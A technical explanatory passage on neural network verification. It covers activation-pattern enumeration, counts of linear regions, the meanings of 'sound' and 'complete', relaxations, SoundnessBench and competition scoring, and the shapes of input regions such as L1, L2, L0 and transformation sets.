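In the running example, the inputs x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, and y = h1 + h2, where h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). The example has two ReLUs, so it has four activation patterns.

| h1 | h2 | Inequalities from the phases | y | Largest y | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x1 + x2 ≥ 1, x1 ≥ x2 | 2x1 − 1 | 1 | the edge x1 = 1 |
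| active | inactive | x1 + x2 ≥ 1, x1 ≤ x2 | x1 + x2 − 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| inactive | active | x1 + x2 ≤ 1, x1 ≥ x2 | x1 − x2 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| inactive | inactive | x1 + x2 ≤ 1, x1 ≤ x2 | 0 | 0 | the whole triangle |

A ReLU changes phase along each diagonal of the square, and the two diagonals cut the square into four triangles, one for each pattern. At the centre, (0.5, 0.5), both ReLUs receive 0, so all four patterns apply, and their formulas all give y = 0.

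For the query y > 1.2, none of the four linear programs has a solution, because y is at most 1 on every triangle, so the answer is UNSAT. Unlike the earlier proof from convexity, this proof would also work if the second layer had negative weights.

For the query y ≥ 0.9, the first pattern has solutions at the points of its triangle where 2x1 − 1 ≥ 0.9, or x1 ≥ 0.95. A solver could return (0.95, 0.5), where h1 and h2 are both 0.45 and y is 0.9. The answer is SAT, so the procedure can stop without checking the other patterns.

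### How many patterns have any inputs

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so it has 2^300 activation patterns, about 2 × 10^90. A computer that solved a billion linear programs every second would need more than 10^73 years to go through them all.

Most of these patterns are empty, meaning no input produces them. For example, with one input and one layer, each ReLU changes phase at a single point on the line. N ReLUs therefore cut the line into at most N + 1 intervals, so at most N + 1 patterns occur on intervals of positive length.

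With n inputs, a first-layer ReLU changes phase where its weighted sum is zero. This is a line if n = 2, a plane if n = 3 and a hyperplane in general. Let R(m, n) be the largest number of regions into which m hyperplanes can cut n-dimensional space. Suppose that m − 1 hyperplanes are already in place when another one arrives. They cross the new hyperplane, which is itself a space of n − 1 dimensions, and cut it into at most R(m − 1, n − 1) pieces. Each piece splits one existing region in two, so

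R(m, n) = R(m − 1, n) + R(m − 1, n − 1)

With no hyperplanes there is one region, and a space of zero dimensions is a single point, so R(0, n) = R(m, 0) = 1. Write C(m, j) for the number of ways to choose j things out of m. Since C(m, j) = C(m − 1, j) + C(m − 1, j − 1), the solution is

R(m, n) = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) attributes this formula to Zaslavsky (1975). The number of regions reaches the maximum exactly when the hyperplanes are in general position, which roughly means that moving them slightly does not change the number.

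Two lines in a plane give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 regions, as in the running example. Three lines give 7, so at least one of the eight patterns has no region. For 50 ReLUs and 5 inputs, the formula gives 2,369,936 regions against 2^50 (about 10^15) patterns, so fewer than one pattern in 400 million has a region.

This reduction depends on having few inputs. If there are at least as many inputs as ReLUs, the sum equals 2^m and every pattern can occur. A first layer of 50 ReLUs that takes a 784-pixel image as input can therefore produce all 2^50 patterns.

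### Deep networks

In a deeper layer, a ReLU's boundary is a flat hyperplane only inside a single region of the earlier layers. It can bend where it crosses into another region, and it can consist of several separate parts. Serra and colleagues give an example with one input and three ReLUs:

ha = ReLU(x)

hb = ReLU(1 − x)

hc = ReLU(4ha + 2hb − 3)

The sum 4ha + 2hb falls until x = 0 and then rises, crossing 3 at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5, so the third ReLU changes phase at both points. The first two ReLUs change phase at x = 0 and x = 1. These four points divide the input range into five intervals, whereas three ReLUs in a single layer could produce at most four.

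Montúfar and colleagues describe this mechanism as folding. The first layers map several parts of the input space onto the same values, so a boundary that a later layer introduces among those values appears in each part. Repeating the fold over many layers can make the number of regions grow exponentially with depth.

Applying the hyperplane formula one layer at a time gives a simple upper bound for deep networks. Inside each region of the earlier layers, the next layer's boundaries are hyperplanes, so they cut that region into at most R(m, n) parts. For a network shaped like the ACAS Xu ones, with 5 inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs, the bound is 2,369,936^6, or about 1.8 × 10^38 regions. A construction by Serra and colleagues, which improves on that of Montúfar and colleagues, shows that some choice of weights for this shape produces at least 2.6 × 10^32 regions. So even a procedure that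 skipped every empty pattern could face far too many linear programs.

Narrow early layers reduce the number of regions, because an inactive ReLU outputs only zero. Suppose a layer of 4 ReLUs feeds a layer of 18. If only two of the first four are active, only two of the second layer's inputs vary, so its 18 boundaries can make at most R(18, 2) = 172 regions. Adding up all the cases gives Serra and colleagues' bound of 9,109 regions for this network. With the layers swapped, 18 ReLUs and then 4, their bound is 4,192,510, nearly all of the 2^22 = 4,194,304 patterns. Both figures assume at least 18 inputs. They also trained networks with 22 ReLUs on MNIST digits, counted the regions exactly, and found a similar asymmetry.

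### Trained networks

The largest possible count comes from carefully chosen weights, and trained networks behave differently. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, study networks with random weights and biases, such as those at the start of training. Under conditions that keep the slopes moderate and the biases spread out, they bound the average number of regions per unit of volume, and the bound does not grow exponentially with depth. Their estimate for the total number, when there are many more ReLUs than inputs, is

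(number of ReLUs)^n / n!

where n is the number of inputs. This is roughly what a single layer with the same number of ReLUs would give.

Along a line through the input space, a ReLU creates many regions only if the value it receives crosses zero many times. This requires either very steep slopes or precisely coordinated weights. Hanin and Rolnick argue that random weights are unlikely to have these features and that training has difficulty producing them. Their earlier paper, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), showed that the average number of regions along a line grows in proportion to the number of ReLUs.

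Hanin and Rolnick's experiments suggest that training changes the number of regions little. A network with two inputs and three layers of 32 ReLUs should have about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. When they trained such networks to memorise random labels for random points, a task that should favour having many regions, the count rose only by a small constant factor. For networks trained on MNIST, they counted regions in two-dimensional slices of the input space, and the counts again stayed close to the estimate.

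For 300 ReLUs and 5 inputs, the estimate is about 2 × 10^10 regions. This is far fewer than 10^38, but it still means solving a great many linear programs. The reduction is much smaller for image networks. When a network has more inputs than ReLUs, Hanin and Rolnick's theorem limits the density of regions only to 2^N, and two-dimensional slices reveal little about a 784-dimensional region.

*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) notes that trained networks typically have fewer regions than the theoretical bounds allow, and that training options affect the number and size of the regions. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that training can leave even fewer occupied patterns than Hanin and Rolnick's results suggest. However, its counts can refer to patterns that occur in a data sample, while a verifier must also rule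 out violations in regions that contain no sampled points.

Counts of linear regions are hard to compare across papers because authors define "linear region" differently. Stargalla and colleagues identify six definitions. Their example network has six ReLUs and therefore 64 possible activation patterns. Seven of these occur, and five of the seven cover an area rather than just a line. The network computes only three different affine functions, because some neighbouring patterns produce the same one, so it has between three and seven regions, depending on the definition. Because the enumeration procedure works with patterns, it may solve several linear programs that involve the same affine function.

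Stargalla and colleagues prove that, unless a widely believed conjecture is false, no polynomial-time algorithm can exactly count the regions of every network, even with one hidden layer. Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, instead estimate the number by sampling patterns. Other algorithms start in one region and move to its neighbours, which avoids trying every empty pattern but still takes at least one step per region.

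### How solvers avoid listing the patterns

Practical solvers rarely fix every phase. They can instead fix the phases of a few ReLUs at a time and give the others weaker linear constraints that hold in both phases, such as h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. Ehlers points out that if the resulting linear program has no solution, no pattern that includes the chosen phases can have one. With k of the N phases fixed, a single linear program can therefore rule out 2^(N − k) patterns.

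In the running example, suppose the solver makes h1 inactive. Then y = h2, and since x1 − x2 is at most 1, h2 is at most 1 in either phase. This rules out y > 1.2 for both patterns with h1 inactive, so the solver doesn't have to choose a phase for h2.

Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, postpones choosing phases. It first finds values that satisfy the linear constraints, ignoring the ReLU constraints. If a pair of values then violates h = ReLU(z), it changes one of the two and repairs any linear constraints this breaks. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only after five such repairs to the same ReLU. In a small example with two ReLUs, it finds a solution without splitting.

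Solvers also don't have to choose a phase for any ReLU whose phase the input region already determines. If x1 in the running example lies between 0.8 and 1, and x2 between 0.4 and 0.6, then x1 + x2 − 1 and x1 − x2 both lie between 0.2 and 0.6. Both ReLUs are therefore active everywhere in this smaller region, and one linear program can answer any query about it. For deeper layers, a solver can compute such ranges one layer at a time. The computed ranges may be wider than the true ones, but if a ReLU's computed range stays on one side of zero, it still determines its phase.

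More ReLUs have a fixed phase over a small input region, which is why Katz and colleagues find robustness around a single input much easier to check than properties of a large region. A split also shrinks the region, so fixing one ReLU's phase can determine others. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) gives an example with x1 between −1 and 1, x2 between 0 and 1, and two ReLUs that receive 2x1 and x1 − x2. If the first ReLU is inactive, x1 is at most 0, so x1 − x2 is also at most 0 and the second ReLU is inactive. If the second ReLU is active, x1 ≥ x2 ≥ 0, so the first is active too, although the paper says that splitting on the second ReLU first determines the first in neither case.

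On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often had to split on only about 10% of the ReLUs before the bounds fixed the rest. Their proof of φ5, the property about a strong right turn, took 58,914 splits, with at most 46 active at once. The solver still ran out of time on four of the 45 networks when it tested φ1.

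## What sound and complete promise

Reluplex's timeout on φ1 was not a wrong answer and did not violate any guarantee of its algorithm. Researchers use "sound" and "complete" to describe a verifier's guarantees, but they do not all define these words the same way.

### Two conventions

Isac and colleagues call a verifier sound if it never returns UNSAT when a counterexample exists and never returns SAT when none does. They call it complete if it terminates on every query. But many tools can also return "unknown", and a program that immediately returned "unknown" on every query would be complete by this definition. Completeness therefore has to mean that, given enough time and memory, the verifier terminates with SAT or UNSAT on every query in the class it handles. Both words have these meanings below.

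Neither guarantee is worth much alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and one that always returns UNSAT is complete.

The other convention comes from logic, where a proof system is sound if everything it proves is true and complete if it can prove everything that is true. By this convention, a verifier is sound if every property it certifies holds, and complete if it can certify every property that holds. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) defines soundness in this one-sided way, requiring that no counterexample exists whenever a verifier claims that a property holds. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) similarly calls verification with approximate bounds "sound but conservative", because a property that holds for the approximation also holds for the network.

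The table shows which guarantee each outcome breaks.

| Outcome | Does the property hold? | Isac and colleagues' convention | Certification convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSAT | no | breaks soundness | breaks soundness |
| SAT | yes | breaks soundness | breaks completeness |
| unknown | yes | breaks completeness | breaks completeness |
| unknown | no | breaks completeness | breaks neither |
| timeout | either | breaks neither | breaks neither |

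The second row matters most in practice. A tool that reports every violation its approximation allows will raise false alarms, but it is still sound under the certification convention. A user who reads SAT as "this network is unsafe" needs the stricter definition.

The competition's scoring also penalises both incorrect SAT and incorrect UNSAT results. According to Ladner and colleagues, a correct result of either kind earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and a timeout, crash or "unknown" scores zero.

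### A true property that approximations miss

In the running example, x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, z1 = x1 + x2 − 1, z2 = x1 − x2, and y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2). The largest possible y is 1, so the property y ≤ 1.2 holds, but two standard approximations fail to prove it.

Interval bounds keep only a lowest and a highest value for each quantity. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, give the rule for a weighted sum: its upper bound uses the highest value of each input with a positive weight and the lowest value of each input with a negative weight. The lower bound does the reverse. This gives:

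- z1 is between 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 + 1 − 1 = 1
- z2 is between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1

The ReLU function never decreases, so applying it to the endpoints gives a range of 0 to 1 for both h1 and h2. Their sum y is therefore at most 2. The true maximum is lower because no input makes h1 and h2 both equal 1, but the intervals don't indicate which inputs produce which values.

The triangle relaxation keeps part of that record. Suppose z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The graph of the ReLU then lies on or above the lines h = 0 and h = z, and on or below the straight line that joins its two endpoints, (l, 0) and (u, u):

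h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

These three lines enclose a triangle, and the relaxation allows any point inside it. With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is h ≤ (z + 1)/2, so

h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2

h2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2

Adding the two cancels x2 and leaves y ≤ x1 + 0.5, which is at most 1.5.

No combination of the triangle constraints can prove an upper bound on y below 1.5, because x1 = 1, x2 = 0.5 and h1 = h2 = 0.75 satisfy all of them and give y = 1.5. The network's real output at that input is 1. A tool that relies on the triangles alone can prove y ≤ 1.6, but for y ≤ 1.2 it has to return "unknown". Returning SAT instead would be unsound.

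An exact solver closes the gap by fixing phases. Making h1 inactive is enough to keep y at or below 1, as before. If h1 is active, the triangle for h2 still allows y = 1.5 at (1, 1), so the solver must also fix h2's phase. It therefore proves the property in three cases. Le and colleagues note that complete verifiers often use easily computed approximate bounds this way to discard cases that need no further splitting.

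### Timeouts

Completeness does not limit how long a method may take. For example, checking all 2^300 activation patterns of an ACAS Xu network is a complete method, even though no computer could ever finish.

Faster complete methods also run out of time. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 (about 5%) of 60,000 robustness properties of six image classifiers. The limit was 1,000 seconds per property, and the timeout rate ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks.

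The tool PyRAT is also described as complete but leaves some instances unsolved in practice. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, its developers call it complete for ReLU networks because it always gives a true or false result "given enough time". On that year's SAT ReLU benchmark, PyRAT found violations in all 50 instances that had one, but proved only nine of the 50 properties that were true.

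Experiments cannot establish that a verifier is complete, because a run stopped early might have finished with more time. Proving completeness takes a mathematical argument about the algorithm, like the one for listing activation patterns. An "unknown" from the triangle relaxation differs from a timeout because the method has already finished, and more time would not change its result.

### Attacks combined with relaxations

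An attack searches for a counterexample by running the network on promising inputs. A common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves an input in the direction that lowers the margin fastest while keeping it inside the region. Attacks can find violations and relaxations can prove that there are none, but a tool that runs both may still leave some queries unanswered.

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, first runs a PGD attack and then tries to prove the property with linear bounds. It returns "unknown" if both fail. Each part can be sound, since a real run of the network confirms any counterexample and the bounds hold for every input. But the combination is not complete. In the running example, y ≤ 1.2 has no counterexample, but the triangle relaxation cannot lower the upper bound on y below 1.5, so the result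 is "unknown". A false property also gets "unknown" if the attack misses every counterexample.

Splitting the problem into smaller parts can fill this gap, depending on how it is split. Agate, another 2026 entrant, combined an attack with interval bounds and repeatedly divided the input region. In the running example, a square of side w that touches the edge x1 = 1, with x2 between a and a + w, has interval bounds h1 ≤ a + w and h2 ≤ 1 − a, so y ≤ 1 + w. Squares elsewhere give no higher bound, so dividing the region into 25 squares of side 0.2 proves y ≤ 1.2.

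The same method never proves the true property y ≤ 1 in exact arithmetic, because 1 + w exceeds 1 however small the squares are. The attack cannot settle the query either, because no input gives y > 1. Splitting on phases proves the property with the same three cases as before. Some verifiers avoid such borderline queries by deliberately accepting a small numerical tolerance.

### Checking an answer

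The competition's organisers check SAT answers by running the counterexamples. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the organisers ignore the output a tool reports and recompute it from the input with a standard program. When two tools disagree, the one that returned SAT has to supply a valid counterexample.

An UNSAT answer comes with no input that the organisers can run through the network to check it. They usually do not know the correct answer, so they credit UNSAT unless another tool refutes it. Wrong answers can therefore earn points. In 2025 the tool NNV returned UNSAT on 190 of the 200 instances in the CIFAR-100 image benchmark and came first on it. When the organisers also scored the results with a tolerance of one millionth for counterexamples, they judged 19 of those answers incorrect, and NNV's score on the benchmark fell to zero.

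One remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check. For y ≤ 1.2, the proof could list the three cases above, each with the inequalities that bound y. Kaulen and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing proof-producing methods only work with particular verifiers, so they cannot be used to test most other verifiers.

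### SoundnessBench

Comparing tools reveals an error only if one of them finds a counterexample, and on hard instances often none does. Zhou and colleagues describe how Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, returned UNSAT on every instance of a 2023 competition benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network. No entrant found a violation in any of them. The organisers later found that Marabou's results were unsound because of problems with an external solver.

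SoundnessBench supplies the missing ground truth by planting counterexamples in networks during training. A verifier that returns UNSAT on an instance with a planted counterexample is wrong. The counterexamples must be hard to find, because many verifiers run an attack first and would otherwise return SAT before reaching the code that produces proofs.

Zhou and colleagues generated random inputs with 10, 25 or 75 numbers each and gave each input one of two labels. Around each input they allowed every number to change by up to 0.2 or 0.5. For half of the inputs they chose a counterexample near a corner of this region, then trained the network towards two conflicting goals:

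- **The planted point gets the wrong label.** The training aims for a lead of only 0.01 for the wrong label, because a larger lead would make the point easier for attacks to find.
- **Everything else in the region gets the right label.** The training corrects the network on points that attacks find, including those from the previous 300 rounds. When the authors used only the latest round's points, none of the planted counterexamples stayed hidden.

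They then attacked the finished networks much harder, using 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each and a second suite of attacks, and kept only the counterexamples that these attacks did not find. This left 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. They added 260 ordinary instances so that developers could not assume every answer was SAT. In the two networks they examined, the hidden counterexamples lay on average less than 0.001 from an input with the right label.

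The benchmark exposed errors in three well-known verifiers. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, returned UNSAT on instances with hidden counterexamples in two networks that use average pooling. An average pooling layer replaces blocks of numbers with their averages. Both tools relied on the same library, which incorrectly treated neighbouring blocks as if they never overlapped or left gaps. Comparing the two tools' answers could have missed the error, since both could give the same wrong answer. The library's developers fixed the error after seeing the test cases.

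The third, the 2023 version of Marabou, returned UNSAT on all ten hidden counterexamples in a network with tanh activations (another S-shaped curve) and on 19 of the 20 in two vision transformers. Its developers suspected the connection to an external solver but did not establish the cause. The benchmark exposed no errors in PyRAT or the 2024 version of Marabou, and none in any tool on the fully connected ReLU networks.

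A clean result is only weak evidence of soundness. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking the ranges the tools computed, then tested them on four of the networks. Neither tool wrongly certified an instance until the researchers had shrunk the ranges by 26% to 50%, so smaller errors could pass unnoticed.

The 2025 competition used a version with 50 instances, all of them SAT according to the benchmark's description. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, whose developers had proposed the benchmark, found counterexamples for all 50. NeuralSAT returned SAT on 30 and UNSAT on 12, while CORA returned UNSAT on 18. By the benchmark's description, those 30 UNSAT answers were wrong. But the main scoring, which allowed no tolerance, gave points for them as well as for the α,β-CROWN SAT answers they contradicted. With a tolerance of one millionth, the organisers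 penalised all 30 UNSAT answers, and NeuralSAT's total on the benchmark fell from 420 points to −1,500. Rounding errors could account for differences this small, and they can themselves make a verifier unsound.

α,β-CROWN's perfect score also shows how such a benchmark can wear out. Once a tool can find the hidden counterexamples, it answers SAT and the instances no longer test its proofs. Zhou and colleagues recommend training new networks against stronger attacks when this happens. The 2026 version, which Ladner and colleagues describe, has 60 instances on two networks, one of them with residual connections, which let values skip layers.

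## How the shape of the input region changes the arithmetic

Once every ReLU's phase is fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program only if linear constraints describe the input region. Other regions can make that problem harder, even for the same network.

### Boxes and polytopes

The simplest region gives each input its own lower and upper limit. When every pixel of an image c may change by at most ε, as in the earlier robustness examples, pixel i must satisfy

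ci − ε ≤ xi ≤ ci + ε

Limiting how much each pixel can change adds two inequalities per input, or 1,568 for a 784-pixel digit. The resulting region is a box, also called an L∞ ball because the L∞ distance between two images is the largest change in any pixel. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) also requires pixel values to stay between 0 and 1. This constraint only moves some of the limits, so the region remains a box.

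A polytope can include constraints that relate inputs to each other. For ACAS Xu, a user could require the intruder to be no faster than the aircraft itself, v_int ≤ v_own, which adds one inequality to each linear program. *PEREGRINN* (Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) accepts any convex polytope as the input region. An exact search accounts for these constraints fully, but cruder methods can ignore them. Suppose the running example also requires x1 + x2 ≤ 1. Then h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) is 0 throughout the region, but interval bounds treat x1 and x2 separately and still allow h1 to reach 1.

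A region can also be a union of several polytopes. Tjeng and colleagues can encode any such union, and the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe allows robustness specifications over several boxes at once. For such a region, the enumeration procedure solves one linear program for each combination of polytope and activation pattern.

### Limiting the total change

An L1 ball limits the sum of all the changes:

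|x1 − c1| + … + |xn − cn| ≤ ε

The absolute values are not linear. One way to remove them is to write an inequality for every combination of plus and minus signs, but Wurm (2026) points out in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that this takes exponentially many inequalities. Two inputs need four, one for each side of a diamond, but a 784-pixel image needs 2^784.

Extra variables avoid this. Give each input a variable ti and require

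ti ≥ xi − ci

ti ≥ ci − xi

t1 + … + tn ≤ ε

Any x in the ball satisfies these constraints with ti = |xi − ci|. Conversely, any x that satisfies them is in the ball, because each ti is at least |xi − ci| and the ti add up to at most ε. The encoding uses n extra variables and 2n + 1 inequalities (1,569 for the digit), and the problem is still a linear program once the activation pattern is fixed.

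The method works only for an upper limit on the distance. If the region consisted of the points at least ε from c, the solver could make the ti arbitrarily large, and the constraints would exclude nothing. To enforce the lower limit, the solver would have to choose a sign for each difference as well as a phase for each ReLU.

### Changing a few pixels

A few-pixel attack changes up to k pixels by any amount and leaves the rest alone. The region of images it can produce, an L0 ball, is not convex. With k = 1, the region contains an image with only the first pixel changed and another with only the second changed, but their average has both pixels changed and so lies outside the region.

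Once the k pixels are chosen, the region is a box in which those pixels range from 0 to 1 and the others keep their original values. The L0 ball is the union of these boxes, one for each choice of pixels. The arithmetic is still linear, but the number of boxes grows quickly with k. A 28×28 image has 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 pairs of pixels and about 2.4 × 10^12 sets of five (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026, *FocusBranch*).

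Verifiers reduce the number of boxes by checking larger sets of pixels. *CoVerD*, presented in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), chooses sets that together contain every possible choice of k pixels. In an example from Deng and colleagues, the sets {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} contain all six pairs of the pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8, so three boxes replace six. If all three boxes give UNSAT, changing any one of these pairs cannot alter the label. If a box gives SAT, the counterexample may change three pixels instead of two, so the verifier has to split that set further.

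FocusBranch sends any set of exactly k pixels that it cannot settle with bounds to an exact solver, so it is complete if that solver is complete. With k = 5, it verified 87.2% of the candidate instances on fully connected networks, compared with 42.5% for the strongest earlier tool, and took 75 seconds on average.

Another approach replaces the L0 ball with its convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains it. The ball's bounding box is too loose to help, because it contains every valid image and no useful classifier gives them all the same label. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) proves that the hull is the part of this box inside a polytope resembling an L1 ball.

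In the running example, if the centre is (0.5, 0.5) and only one input may change, the L0 ball is a cross, and its convex hull is the diamond with the same four tips. An UNSAT result on the diamond also holds for the cross. But the diamond contains points such as (0.7, 0.7), where both inputs have changed, so a counterexample found in the diamond may lie outside the cross.

### Euclidean balls

An L2 ball limits the ordinary straight-line distance from c:

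(x1 − c1)² + … + (xn − cn)² ≤ ε²

An L2 ball is a single convex constraint, but it is quadratic, so fixing the activation pattern does not reduce the problem to a linear program. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, notes that L1 and L∞ are the only Lp distances that give linear constraints.

The first hidden unit of the running example shows how much the choice of distance matters. The input region has centre (0.5, 0.5) and radius 0.5, and d1 and d2 are the changes to the two inputs from the centre. Then h1 = ReLU(d1 + d2), and the query is whether h1 can be at least 0.6.

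| Region | Constraint | Largest h1 | Where | h1 ≥ 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ ball (square) | d1 and d2 both between −0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | (1, 1) | SAT |
| L2 ball (disc) | d1² + d2² ≤ 0.25 | √2/2 ≈ 0.707 | about (0.854, 0.854) | SAT |
| L1 ball (diamond) | sizes of d1 and d2 add up to at most 0.5 | 0.5 | the edge from (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 1) | UNSAT |

The point (0.8, 0.8) is a witness for both SAT answers. It gives h1 = 0.6, and its straight-line distance from the centre is about 0.42.

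The maximum for the disc is irrational, although every number in the query is rational. A linear program with rational coefficients over a bounded polytope always has a rational maximum, because the maximum occurs at a vertex. Each vertex is the solution of linear equations with rational coefficients, so its coordinates are fractions of limited length. A disc has no vertices, and a solver that stores numbers as fractions cannot represent the point where h1 is largest exactly. Proofs that rely on short rational vertices therefore do not apply to L2 balls.

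The yes-or-no query doesn't need that point, however. For a fixed activation pattern, the phases and the violation define a polyhedron, and the solver can find its nearest point to c. If the squared distance is at most ε², the answer for that pattern is SAT. In the example, the nearest point with x1 + x2 − 1 ≥ 0.6 is (0.8, 0.8), at a squared distance of 0.18, which is below 0.25, so the answer is SAT. For h1 ≥ 0.75, the nearest point is (0.875, 0.875), at a squared distance of 0.28125, which is above 0.25, so the answer is UNSAT. Every number in this calculation is rational.

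Finding the nearest point is a convex quadratic program, meaning that the solver minimises a convex quadratic function under linear constraints. *Hesse's Redemption* (2025) lists convex quadratic programming among the problems solvable exactly in polynomial time. A more general theorem by Vavasis, which *Complexity, Exactness, and Rationality in Polynomial Optimization* (2020) cites, covers any system of linear inequalities plus one quadratic inequality, all with rational coefficients. If such a system has a solution, it has a rational one of moderate length. *Mixed-integer Quadratic Programming is in NP* (2014) extends Vavasis's work to problems in which some variables must be integers, such as the 0-or-1 variables that some encodings use for phases.

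So the L2 constraint adds less computational difficulty than its nonlinearity might suggest. Wurm (2026) explains why in a related case, where two inputs must be more than a given distance apart. The network contributes only linear constraints, and the single nonlinear constraint is outside the network. If each layer multiplied unknowns together, composing the layers would produce polynomials of high degree.

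L2 balls are still difficult for tools designed around boxes. The corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times as far for a 784-pixel image. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a network with about 65,000 neurons on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The verifier α-CROWN, which uses boxes to bound the ReLUs, proved L2 robustness for 2.5% of the images. Their own method, which uses the ball directly, proved it for 63.5%. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that this advantage is smaller for networks whose training did not limit how steeply their outputs can change.

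These methods are approximate. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) presents GeoCert, an algorithm that works exactly with the network's linear pieces and handles L2 and the other convex norms.

### Regions defined by a transformation

Norms treat each pixel's change separately, but many ordinary changes to a photograph affect all the pixels together. To brighten or darken an image c, for example, add the same number b to every pixel:

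xi = ci + b, with −0.1 ≤ b ≤ 0.1

This adds one unknown and one linear equation per pixel, so the problem is still a linear program once the pattern is fixed. Changing the contrast, xi = a·ci + b, is also linear, because ci is a known number. If the camera cuts off values below 0 and above 1, each pixel becomes ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), where z is the value before the cut. This adds either-or choices to the query, but the query stays piecewise-linear.

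Blurring can be linear too, with the blur weights as the unknowns, because each blurred pixel is a weighted sum of known pixels. Tjeng and colleagues note that their verifier could handle convolutions of the original image, as long as the resulting images form a union of polytopes.

Shifting an image is harder. To move it right by a fraction s of a pixel, a program can replace each pixel ci with (1 − s)·ci + s·c(i−1), a mix of the pixel and its left neighbour that is linear in s. Longer shifts use different neighbours, which gives finitely many linear pieces. But also shifting the image down by a fraction t mixes four pixels, with weights (1 − s)(1 − t), s(1 − t), (1 − s)t and st. The product st makes the constraints quadratic, and unlike the L2 constraint, they need not be convex.

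Rotation by an angle θ moves the sampling point for a pixel at (u, v) to

(u cos θ + v sin θ, v cos θ − u sin θ)

When an image is rotated by an angle θ, interpolating between the four surrounding pixels multiplies the rotated coordinates together. Replacing cos θ and sin θ with unknowns p and q, where p² + q² = 1, gives polynomial constraints, which require nonlinear real arithmetic rather than linear arithmetic.

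To keep the arithmetic linear, a user can enclose all the rotated images in a box or a polytope. An UNSAT result still proves the property, but a SAT result may come from an image that no rotation produces. Splitting the range of angles into short intervals makes the enclosures tighter.

### Transformations as extra layers

The transformation can also become part of the network. Let T be the function that turns the parameters p into an image. The verifier then checks the combined network N(T(p)) over a range of p. For brightness, T is one affine layer with the single input b, a weight of 1 for each pixel and the original pixel values as biases. The input region shrinks from a set of 784-pixel images to the interval from −0.1 to 0.1. As long as T uses only affine maps and ReLUs, the combined network is piecewise-linear and the earlier finiteness argument still applies.

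Wurm (2024) adds layers that map one norm ball onto another. The layers go through the inputs in order and limit each input's change from the centre to what remains of a total budget ε. In the running example, with a budget of 0.5, they move (1, 1) to (1, 0.5) and leave every point of the diamond where it is. A query about the original network on the diamond thus becomes a query about the longer network on the disc or the square, so a verifier for L2 balls could also answer L1 queries.

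The layers in front can also be a learned image generator, which turns a short list of numbers into an image. Some of these numbers are latent variables, which control features that nobody specified by hand. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a generator draws a camera view of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network, the discriminator, estimates the distance from the image. The input region is a small range of requested distances and latent variables, and the property requires the estimate to stay within a slightly larger range of distances.

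An UNSAT answer to such a query covers only the images that the generator produces from that region, so the guarantee excludes any real photograph that the generator cannot reproduce. The proof also concerns the generator and discriminator together. It shows that the discriminator's estimate is close to the requested distance, but the image might show the vehicle at another distance, or no recognisable vehicle at all. If the answer is SAT, a person can at least generate the image and look at it.

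This gap disappears when only the generator's output matters. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) starts from random latent points and searches for nearby points whose outputs satisfy a requirement. It then grows a box around each point it finds, as long as a network verifier can prove the requirement for the whole box and the box does not overlap another. The restricted generator draws its latent inputs only from these boxes, so all its outputs satisfy the requirement, even if they imitate real data poorly.

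Generators also make L2 balls more important. Chiu, Chen and colleagues note that researchers commonly model changes in an image's content as L2 changes to the input of generative layers. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues likewise see robustness questions moving from pixels to latent variables, where L2 distance is the natural measure. If the generator is piecewise-linear, fixing an activation pattern gives the nearest-point problem described above. Many generators end in a tanh, however, and that layer has no activation patterns.

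### Unbounded regions

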